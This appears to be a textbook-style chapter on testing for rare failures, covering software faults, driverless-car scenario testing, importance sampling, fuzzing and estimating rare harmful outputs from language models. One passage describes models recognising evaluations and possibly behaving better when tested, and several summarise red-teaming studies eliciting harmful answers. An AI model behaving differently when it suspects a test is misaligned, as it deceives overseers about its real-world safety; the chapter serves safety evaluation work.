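On this evidence, the American standards institute NIST recommends in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that testers cover all combinations of four to six factors, which is feasible for many programs. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 possible combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but accepts that it guarantees nothing.

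The recommendation rests on failures that somebody had already triggered, reported and understood. The same browser or medical device could contain a fault that needs ten conditions and does not appear in the data. Kuhn and colleagues also limit the claim to software whose inputs take few values and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events. Where an input has many values, testers divide its range into classes and try one value from each, assuming that all values in a class behave alike. For the braking controller, a tester might treat everything from 80 to 100 km/h as one class and try only 85, a speed at which the fault does not occur. The Pentium's divider has only two inputs, but no practical set of classes would have isolated its dangerous divisors unless the tester already knew how the table worked.

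The failures in these studies came from ordinary software and a rule-based planner, so they give no reason to expect that a neural network's failures will come from combinations of six factors or fewer. A neural network's output may depend slightly on every pixel of an image.

### Timing and accumulated state

A test can use the right combination of inputs and still miss a fault that depends on timing. On 14 August 2003, alarm software stopped working in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, a power company. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes the official finding that, without the alarm, operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees. They took no action that might have contained the problem, and the blackout spread across eight states and Ontario.

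The cause was a *race condition*, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which programs running at the same time carry out their steps. Suppose two programs add alarms to a shared list. Each reads the length of the list, writes its alarm in the next free place and then increases the length by one. If the second program reads the length before the first has increased it, both write to the same place and one alarm overwrites the other. Programmers prevent this by making each program lock the list while using it. The Register (2004) reported that a coding error in FirstEnergy's system, supplied by GE Energy, let two processes write to the same data structure at once.

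The clash could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and a tester who repeats the same inputs does not control the order of the steps. Two programs that take 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. A company spokesman told Electricity Forum that the fault had never appeared before that day. GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to identify it, and could reproduce the crash only by inserting delays into the code while feeding in alarms.

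Collisions also become much more frequent under load. If two programs each use a shared list for one millisecond at random moments, averaging once a minute, they collide about once in three weeks. At ten times a second each, they collide about once every five seconds. The collision rate depends on the product of the two programs' activity, so a 600-fold rise in the activity of each causes a 360,000-fold rise in collisions. Testing an alarm system under light load may therefore reveal very little about how it will behave in an emergency.

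The Boeing 787 had a fault that depended on elapsed time alone. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that an aircraft that had been powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow and put every unit into failsafe mode at once. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* quotes the warning that this could happen in any phase of flight, and adds that Boeing had found the problem itself. The 248-day limit suggests a counter that advances a hundred times a second and overflows after 2^31 counts, since 2^31 hundredths of a second is 248.55 days.

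No number of shorter trials would reveal this fault. A thousand aircraft could each run for 200 days without a break, a total of 200,000 days of operation, and the fault would not appear. Spare units do not help, because all four reach the limit at the same time if a crew switches them on together. A programmer who reads the code can find the limit with one multiplication, and a tester who can set the counter just short of it will see the overflow within seconds. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals. In 2018 it replaced that order with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which required new software.

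### Code that runs without failing

Tests that ran every line of the braking controller's code would still miss its fault. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a real fault of this kind in CGIF, a code library for writing GIF images. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 had found it while searching open-source software for security flaws.

GIF images use a compression method called LZW. The compressor builds a dictionary of pixel sequences as it reads the image, so that it can represent a repeated sequence with one short code. When the dictionary is full, the compressor emits a special "clear" code and starts a new one. The CGIF library reserved memory for the output on the assumption that compressed data never takes more room than the original. *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), Anthropic's technical record of the flaw, explains that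 the library reserved room for one code per pixel, a clear code at the start and a code at the end, but not for the clear codes in between.

With most images this does no harm. A photograph of a million pixels contains many repeated sequences, so the compressor needs far fewer than a million codes and has room for the extra ones. But someone can arrange the pixels so that no code covers more than one of them. The image then needs a million codes for its pixels, plus roughly 260 clear codes if the GIF dictionary has 4,096 entries. There is no room for the clear codes, so the program writes past the end of its reserved memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

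The ordinary photograph also fills the dictionary, so it makes the program run the lines that emit clear codes. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could cover every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it. They add that the flaw would be hard to find by *fuzzing*, which is automatic testing with very many generated inputs. By contrast, in their example from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, fuzzers seldom reached the faulty line because so many conditions had to be met first, and a coverage report would have shown that gap.

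Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in comparing it favourably with older tools. The flaw is not in doubt, since CGIF's maintainer repaired it in version 0.5.1, according to The Hacker News (2026). It is less clear who or what found it first. According to the technical record, a different Claude model found the flaw and nobody had yet triggered it by running the code, whereas the February post describes a working demonstration. The two accounts may concern separate findings.

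Code coverage is even less useful for a learned component. Each unit in the pedestrian detector runs the same few lines of code, which output either zero or a positive number. One photograph will usually produce both results across the units, so it can exercise every line and both branches even if the network makes mistakes on other images.

### Failures that nobody notices

A trial counts as a pass if the oracle misses the failure. The Pentium gave no sign that a quotient was wrong, and Nicely noticed only because he had a second answer to compare it with. Failures are harder to detect in language models, because a question can have many acceptable answers and even a model without the fault gets some questions wrong.

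Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened the answers of its Claude models in August and early September that year. All three were in the software and hardware configuration that delivers the models to users.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used the company's programming tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones.

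A model produces its answer one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Some users who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The behaviour then changed with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail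 the next time.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and releasing changes to small groups first. It concluded that these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation.

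A fault that affects few requests can be hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of benchmark questions correctly, but only 60 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average falls from 80 to 79.84 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a tester needs about a million questions before the misrouting begins and another million after. If 16 per cent are misrouted, the average falls to 76.8 per cent, and about 2,600 questions each time are enough. Using the same questions both times would reduce these numbers, but only if the tests pass through the same servers as users' requests.

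A narrow check can detect some faults much better than an average score can. A short program that looks for Thai characters in answers to English questions would catch that failure the first time it appeared in a test. Such a program is reliable and easy to run, but someone has to know what to look for before writing it. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and evaluations designed to distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

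### Trials that differ from use

Software from the Ariane 4 rocket had worked in flight, but when its successor, Ariane 5, used it in 1996, a numerical conversion failed and the rocket was lost. Kuhn and colleagues point out that only one condition was needed to trigger the fault, a horizontal velocity greater than Ariane 4 had reached. More flights of the older rocket would not have tested the software at that speed.

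High mileage can hide the same difficulty in driverless taxis already in use. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove round a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The agency noted that Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week, and it thought similar incidents had probably happened before. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted around 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had already changed the software.

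Only encounters with stopped school buses test for this fault, and few miles include one. Buses pick up and drop off children during a few hours on school days, so driving at night, at weekends and in the summer holidays provides almost no evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped bus once in 50,000 miles and handles one encounter in a hundred wrongly. In 100 million miles, the fleet would have 2,000 encounters and make 20 mistakes. That is only one mistake in 5 million miles, but a one per cent chance of passing a bus while children are crossing is not acceptable. None of the 20 mistakes would appear in the crash statistics unless a car hit someone. Waymo's low injury rate is therefore consistent with its trouble with school buses.

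Test tracks and simulators differ from real roads in more obvious ways, and engineers can measure some of the differences. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, which can directly affect the result. Developers publish *system cards*, reports on how they evaluated a new model and what they found. Recent ones describe models that sometimes write, in the reasoning before an answer, that a situation looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave.

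If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will seem safer in trials than it is in use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only about 300 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. By the rule of three, those 300 rule out a failure rate above one in a hundred, rather than the one in a thousand that 3,000 informative trials would. If the model recognises every test, running more trials won't provide any of this evidence.

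Testers do not know what proportion of tests a model recognises. They can count how often it writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise one without writing so. Such a remark also does not prove that the model would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test. Comparing its behaviour in recognised and unrecognised tests is suggestive at best, because scenarios that look artificial may also differ in other ways, such as how strongly they invite misconduct. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use, but they then have to check that the model finds them harder to distinguish from ordinary requests.

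## Scenario testing and the simulation of rare events

A tester who suspects that a car mishandles stopped school buses can use a simulator to put a bus in front of the car on every run, vary its position and the light, and stage thousands of encounters in a day. This is *scenario testing*, and it avoids the many uneventful miles a road trial would need to meet as many buses. The results show how the car handles situations that somebody chose. Estimating how often it will fail in service takes further steps, each of which can go wrong.

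### From a description to a search

Zhao and colleagues set out four levels at which testers describe a scenario. The first is an ordinary sentence, such as "a van pulls in ahead of the car in the rain", and the second is the same content in a form a computer can read. The third, a *logical scenario*, gives each quantity a range, such as 15 to 35 metres per second for the car's speed and 5 to 60 metres for the gap when the van pulls in. Other ranges might cover the van's speed and braking, the road's grip and the error in the car's distance sensor. The fourth, a *concrete scenario*, fixes one value for each quantity and is ready to run. Six quantities with 20 values each give 64 million concrete scenarios, so testers seldom try them all.

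To search for rare failures in simulation, testers need a measure of danger as well as a pass or fail result. One simple measure is the smallest gap between two vehicles during a run. Suppose three runs end without a collision, but with smallest gaps of 12, 5 and 1.5 metres. All three pass, but the gaps show which settings bring the car closest to a crash. A search program can make small changes to the third run, keep those that reduce the gap, and repeat until the vehicles collide.

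An unrestricted search soon produces crashes that no driver could avoid. A car that needs 39 metres to stop will hit an obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead, whatever its software does. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call such a result a *false rejection* and argue that most methods of generating critical scenarios are prone to it because they do not account for what the vehicle can physically do.

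The opposite mistake is *false acceptance*, in which a car passes a test by luck. Li and colleagues give the example of a car joining a main road while another approaches the same point at the same speed. If a collision requires both cars to be within 5 metres of that point at once, it can happen only when their starting distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the tests spread that difference evenly between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never checks for other traffic will pass 90 per cent of them.

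To avoid both mistakes, Li and colleagues calculate the hardest version of a test that the car can still pass. In their merging test, the other car approaches at the speed limit and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond the junction. The test car can safely go first only if it reaches the junction before the other car and then has room to stop. The tester can use the car's measured acceleration and braking to calculate the shortest distances that allow this.

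### The likeliest route to a collision

Some dangers develop through a series of small events, which a fixed list of parameters describes badly, so *adaptive stress testing* searches over whole sequences of events. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

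The simulator flies aircraft towards each other. At each step the search program controls the chance events, such as how the pilots manoeuvre, and a statistical model of air traffic supplies the probability of each event. A run counts as a failure if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program scores each run by adding the logarithms of its events' probabilities, then subtracts a penalty if the run did not end in failure. The penalty grows with the distance between the aircraft. Adding the logarithms ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would, so the most probable failure scores highest among the failures. The program uses the scores of earlier runs to decide which choices to explore next.

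The probabilities make the search more likely to return an ordinary failure, such as a slow response at an awkward moment, which engineers have more reason to fix. Without them, it might return an encounter in which both pilots do the opposite of every instruction for half a minute. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues found more near-collisions, and more probable ones, this way than by random simulation. But these examples don't establish the total probability of failure, which is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence that ends badly, because a search may find only a few of those sequences.

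### Sampling where the failures are

*Importance sampling* estimates the total. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution *q* in which failures are common, instead of from the operational profile *p*, and then corrects for the difference. If *h*(*x*) is 1 when scenario *x* ends in failure and 0 when it does not, the estimate from *n* runs is

(1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where the sum is over the scenarios drawn. If a scenario is a thousand times as common in the test as in use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

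If a car fails in one scenario in a million, plain sampling needs about 10^8 runs to estimate the failure rate with an error of 10 per cent. This is because the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so the tester needs 100 failures. A sampler could instead draw failing scenarios half the time, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Every failing scenario would then be 500,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each failure is weighted by 2 × 10^-6 to correct for this. In 100 runs the tester would see about 50 failures, give or take 5. The estimated failure rate would be 50 × 2 × 10^-6 / 100, or one in a million, with the same 10 per cent error from a millionth of the runs. A perfect sampler would draw only failing scenarios, in the same proportions as in use. The estimate would then have no sampling error, because every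 run would count as exactly one in a million.

However, a tester could build either sampler only by knowing exactly which scenarios fail, which is what the test is meant to find out. Real samplers are therefore approximations, usually based on an earlier search.

### A failure region that the sampler misses

Now suppose the same car also fails in a second, unrelated set of scenarios, which make up four in a million of those it meets, and the sampler never draws them. The true failure rate is then five in a million, but the tester still sees about 50 failures in 100 runs and reports a rate of one in a million, plus or minus 10 per cent. The tester cannot tell from the data that this estimate is five times too low, and more runs with the same sampler would only narrow its margin of error.

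In theory, the tester can prevent this by giving some probability to every failing scenario that can occur in use, which makes the estimate correct on average. Drawing half the runs from the ordinary operational profile is enough. In practice this hardly helps a small test, because no single estimate comes near the true value. If a test has 100 runs, half of them drawn from the ordinary profile, the chance that it includes the second kind of failure is about one in 5,000. In the other 4,999 tests out of 5,000, the estimate is still about one in a million. In the remaining test, a single failure of the second kind counts as 2, because the tester drew such scenarios half as often as they occur in use, and the estimate jumps to 2 per cent, which is 4,000 times too high.

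By the rule of three, the tester needs about 750,000 ordinary runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the second kind of failure at least once. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to find the failures it is designed to find, but the evidence about all other failures is still limited by the number of ordinary runs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tests two existing methods on a small language model that writes children's stories. Both methods learn to steer a model towards a chosen kind of rare output, in this case very toxic stories. For one opening line, plain sampling put the rate of such stories at 4.4 in 100,000, and both methods came within 8 per cent of that. Lowering the threshold so that milder stories also counted as toxic raised the rate to 29 in 100,000, but the two methods, reusing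 the same samples, gave only 11 and 12 in 100,000, about 60 per cent too low.

### Accelerated tests on a real track

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes the best-known use of importance sampling for driverless cars. A real automated car drove round a motorway track and an urban track while a computer fed simulated vehicles into its software as if they were on the road. Most of the time, these vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic. Occasionally, a neural network made one of them do something dangerous, and the researchers weighted the results by how often such a manoeuvre occurs in real traffic. To train the network on these rare events, they cut the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000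 times faster.

A factor of 1,000 would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000. The comparison is rough, because the estimate can be only as accurate as its traffic model, and recorded traffic contains very few of the manoeuvres that lead to deaths. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues also found that statistical estimates from scenario tests mostly covered particular kinds of scenario rather than everything a car might meet.

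### Does passing a hard test cover the easier ones?

Testers who concentrate on the hardest scenarios usually assume that a car that passes them would also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this in simulation on eight openly available autopilots. Four have separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a route, and four are end-to-end systems, which use a learned component to turn sensor data into driving more directly. The cars had to merge, change lanes and cross two kinds of junction. To make a test easier, the researchers moved the other vehicles further away, so every safe way of driving in the harder test remained safe.

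Five of the eight systems sometimes passed a harder test and then failed an easier one. These were all four end-to-end systems and only one of the modular ones, Apollo. In the types of scenario where this happened, it affected between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent of test cases. In 12.7 per cent of its merging tests, Apollo also made the less dangerous mistake of waiting when it had room to go.

Failures were more common in borderline cases, where going first was barely possible and the autopilot often overestimated how fast its car could get through. One system failed in this way in 71.5 per cent of its tests at junctions with yield signs. A search for dangerous conditions should find those failures, but it may well miss the ones in easier conditions because it moves towards more dangerous ones.

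A car that completes a manoeuvre safely may fail if it starts partway through, although testers also tend to assume that it would be safe. Li and colleagues tested Apollo braking from 30 metres per second, then started it at 27.5, a speed it had passed through in the first test. It needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 in the second test than in the first. For another autopilot, Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres, and only one of the eight autopilots tested braked consistently. Carla crossed a junction safely, but hit the other car when the researchers restarted the test partway through the same crossing. One possible reason is that an autopilot's output depends on what it was doing a moment earlier, as well as on current speeds and distances. If so, a test that begins mid-manoeuvre may not reproduce what the car would do on the road.

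These are open systems in simple simulated traffic, so the percentages are of little use for judging commercial robotaxis. But the assumption is about software in general, and with five counterexamples out of eight, it needs evidence in any particular car.

### When to stop testing

Many teams stop testing when they have covered a set share of the possible scenarios. Zhao and colleagues object that this share depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide quantities such as speed. The same tests cover a much larger share if speed is divided into bands of 10 km/h instead of 1 km/h. Even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Zhao and colleagues argue that testers should estimate the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use, and stop when that probability is acceptably low.

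If the logical scenarios together include everything the car meets, its overall probability of failure is found by multiplying the failure rate in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs, then adding the results. Suppose the car fails in 2 per cent of encounters with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at night, and these encounters make up one in 10,000 of the situations it meets. They contribute two failures per million situations. If the car also fails once in every 10,000 other situations, those contribute about 100 failures per million. The pedestrian scenario then accounts for only about 2 per cent of the failures, though these may be the most serious ones.

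The same arithmetic determines whether scenario tests find a fault sooner than random driving does. If a fault affects one case in 100 within a single logical scenario, and a tester divides 10,000 runs equally among 100 logical scenarios, the 100 runs in the faulty scenario have a 63 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If that scenario makes up only one in 10,000 real situations, 10,000 random samples of ordinary driving have a 1 per cent chance. If it makes up one in ten, the random samples are almost certain to expose the fault and do better than the scenario tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Their simple model assumes that the car has a single fault and that a repair never introduces another.

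### How closely the simulator matches the road

A failure rate measured in simulation may not match the real car's rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against a sample of real tests before relying on it. In their invented example, a near miss counts as a failure. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated tests (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91 per cent. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 tests (2.9 per cent), which meets the 95 per cent requirement.

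The tester then runs 50,000 simulated tests and obtains a rate of 2.83 per cent, plus or minus 0.15 points. That margin applies only to the simulator. The road tests gave a rate of 3.4 per cent with a margin of about 1.6 points, and the agreed tolerance was 2 points, more than half of either rate. A report that gave only the simulated figure would make the car's behaviour on the road seem far better known than it is.

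Comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation is almost useless when failures are rare. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, 500 road tests will nearly always contain no failures. So will 500 runs in a simulator that leaves out the cause of the failures, and the two rates will match. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that confidence in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and how engineers built it. They add that quite different failures can produce equal rates, and that a simulator that misses real hazards is much worse than one that reports false ones.

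### Rare answers from a language model

Testers of language models need no simulator, because they can run the model itself. But chance still affects both which request arrives and which of many possible answers the model gives. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the first of these on very small models. They drew random inputs, always took the model's highest-scoring next token, and tried to estimate how often it would be a particular token. They knew from running about 4.3 billion inputs that the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

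One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another group worked without searching. It split the model's internal state on each run into two parts, then combined the first part from one run with the second part from another, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure.

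Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models again and found a weakness in each approach. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Recombining internal states tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. They also pointed out that the earlier comparison had adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

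Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester runs a batch of cases, keeps the 10 per cent that came closest to failure, and makes slightly altered copies to form a new batch. Six stages, each passed by one case in ten, reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In ideal conditions, estimating that probability with a 10 per cent error takes about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu applied the method to the models' internal states. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal states did not fit the real one. They suggest that a tester who most fears underestimating the risk of a catastrophe may prefer the method that errs on the high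 side.

The second source of chance, the model's choice of answer, matters more than a typical safety test would suggest. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

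Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled answers from it, and weighted the results with the importance-sampling formula. They matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They then tested how much the wording of a request matters. For one request about demeaning a person because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. The first figure is too small to check by plain sampling, but the difference shows that testing one wording reveals little about another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

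Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of the unsafe version. They generate many answers at once, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how they seem to be developing. They then copy answers from the rare groups and drop some from the common ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps the same total probability. In the test with the lowered toxicity threshold, the best versions of this method gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the true rate. The gain in efficiency can be small, however. For another story opening, which led to a toxic ending about once in 80,000 times, the method was at best about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself.

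### Forecasting from the worst of a small sample

A developer may want to know how likely a model is to respond in an unwanted way to the worst of the many requests that arrive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each test request an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model answers it in the unwanted way. It then uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

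In this forecasting method, the logarithm of the highest probability that any request elicits a failure shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten. Suppose that probability is 10^-8 for the worst request in 100 and 10^-4 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method forecasts 10^-2 for the worst in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet should expect 100,000 requests after release to include one that elicits a failure one time in ten.

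Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on the company's Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each small sample and compared the forecasts with much larger samples. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts for the worst request were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

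Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a system. The forecasts are also sensitive to a few values. In the example, if the worst request in 1,000 had a probability of 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues presented their sampling method partly as a remedy for this.

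The method was accurate for increases of up to a thousandfold, and Jones and colleagues expect it to work for larger ones. They assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. That assumption may fail when people change their tactics after a model refuses them.

### Situations outside the description

Scenario tests can estimate failure rates only for situations that their parameters can describe. A scenario defined by speeds, distances, grip and sensor noise never includes a horse in the road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. If one real situation in 10,000 includes something like this, the failure rate in use may be up to one in 10,000 higher than the simulated rate, even if the simulated rate is exact for the situations it covers. A system with a simulated rate of one failure in a million could then fail up to about 100 times as often in use.

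Testers can measure how often real situations fall outside the scenario description only by observing the world. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 randomly chosen real situations that all fit the description. For a rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million. Collecting these is much easier than driving a test car through 3 million situations without a crash, because any vehicle with cameras can record them, but someone still has to notice when a situation does not fit.

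For the scenarios the description covers, the tests produce an estimate, and a scenario between two tested ones may still fail. For a guarantee, engineers need a fact that connects the tested scenarios to the untested ones. Li and colleagues give conditions for this. If starting faster never leaves a car travelling slower after it brakes over a given distance, then one successful stop from 30 metres per second proves that the car can stop in the same distance from every lower speed. No number of test runs can establish that condition for all speeds, so engineers have to derive it from the design of the braking software.

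## Fuzzing and red-teaming

Scenario tests cover situations that somebody has thought to describe. In *fuzzing*, a program generates the inputs, most of which nobody would think to try. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* that the inputs may even be malformed. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail and can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. Fuzzers and red teams find many faults that ordinary tests miss, but it is harder to know what to conclude when they find nothing.

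### How a fuzzer works its way into a program

Most modern fuzzers are *coverage-guided*. The tester supplies a few valid files, called seeds, and adds instructions to the program that record which branches run. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting a block, and runs the program on the result. If the altered file makes the program take a new branch, the fuzzer keeps the file and alters it again later. Otherwise it usually discards the file. The popular fuzzer AFL also keeps a file that makes the program take a known branch sufficiently more often than before (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*).

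Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks those bytes one at a time. A random file has one chance in 4.3 billion of beginning that way. A guided fuzzer that sets one of the four bytes to a random value has one chance in 1,024 of getting the first byte right. It keeps that file because the program has moved on to the next check, then works on the second byte. Finding all four bytes takes about 4,000 runs on average. If the program compared all four bytes at once, a partly correct file would reach no new branch, and the fuzzer would have to guess all four together.

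*Symbolic execution* computes inputs instead of guessing them. A tool collects the conditions that an input must meet to follow a particular path through the program, and a solver finds an input that meets them all. This method would find the four bytes immediately, but large programs have far too many paths to solve one by one.

Fuzzers usually detect faults by watching for crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so testers add *sanitizers*, which insert extra checks into the program (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). AddressSanitizer, for example, stops the program when it writes past the end of its reserved memory, as CGIF could.

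### Rules in place of crashes

A fuzzer would probably miss the fault in the braking controller, because a few inputs exercise both of its branches and a stopping distance of zero does not crash it. *Property-based testing* checks a rule that should hold for every input instead of looking for crashes. For the controller, a tester might state that if the brakes come on at one speed, they also come on at any higher speed with the same gap. The testing tool then generates speeds and gaps and looks for a counterexample. With a gap of 20 metres, the brakes come on at 20 metres per second but not at 26, because the squared speed has wrapped round and the computed stopping distance is only 1.3 metres. The tester didn't have to know the right distance or suspect that the field was too narrow.

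A property-based test detects only violations of the stated rule. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give the example of a sorting function and the rule that each number in the result must be no larger than the next. A faulty function that always returned an empty list would satisfy that rule, so the tester also has to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input.

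Maaz and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can run programs, to propose and test properties, which are rules the code should obey. The agent works from a function's code, name and documentation. On more than 100 Python packages it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged 56 per cent valid, and 32 per cent both valid and worth reporting. When they had the model score all the reports, 86 per cent of the top-scoring ones were valid.

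One valid report was about a function in the numerical library NumPy that should return only positive numbers but sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Another was about a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes gave a day other than Sunday. The maintainers of that package replied that this was intended because the function can use a different calendar, so the agent had found a real counterexample to a rule the package was never meant to follow.

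### What the next discovery costs

Google has fuzzed its own and other open-source software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. By 2020 this had exposed about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 other projects. Böhme and Falk studied records from fuzzing nearly 300 programs and found that twice as many machines find the same faults in half the time. But to find more faults in the same time, a tester has to multiply the number of machines for each additional fault.

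Some faults are much easier to hit than others. Suppose a program has ten faults that each affect one input in a million, ten that affect one in 10 million, ten that affect one in 100 million, and so on. A few million random inputs will expose most of the first ten. The next ten take ten times as many inputs, and the ten after that a hundred times as many.

Böhme and Falk treat this as an empirical law, and some programs did worse. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In a library for reading XML files, discoveries unexpectedly sped up partway through a three-month run, so a slow spell doesn't reliably show that the search is nearly finished. The researchers calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timings of ordinary runs and assuming that the machines would share every result instantly, so their estimates of the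 computing power needed are optimistic.

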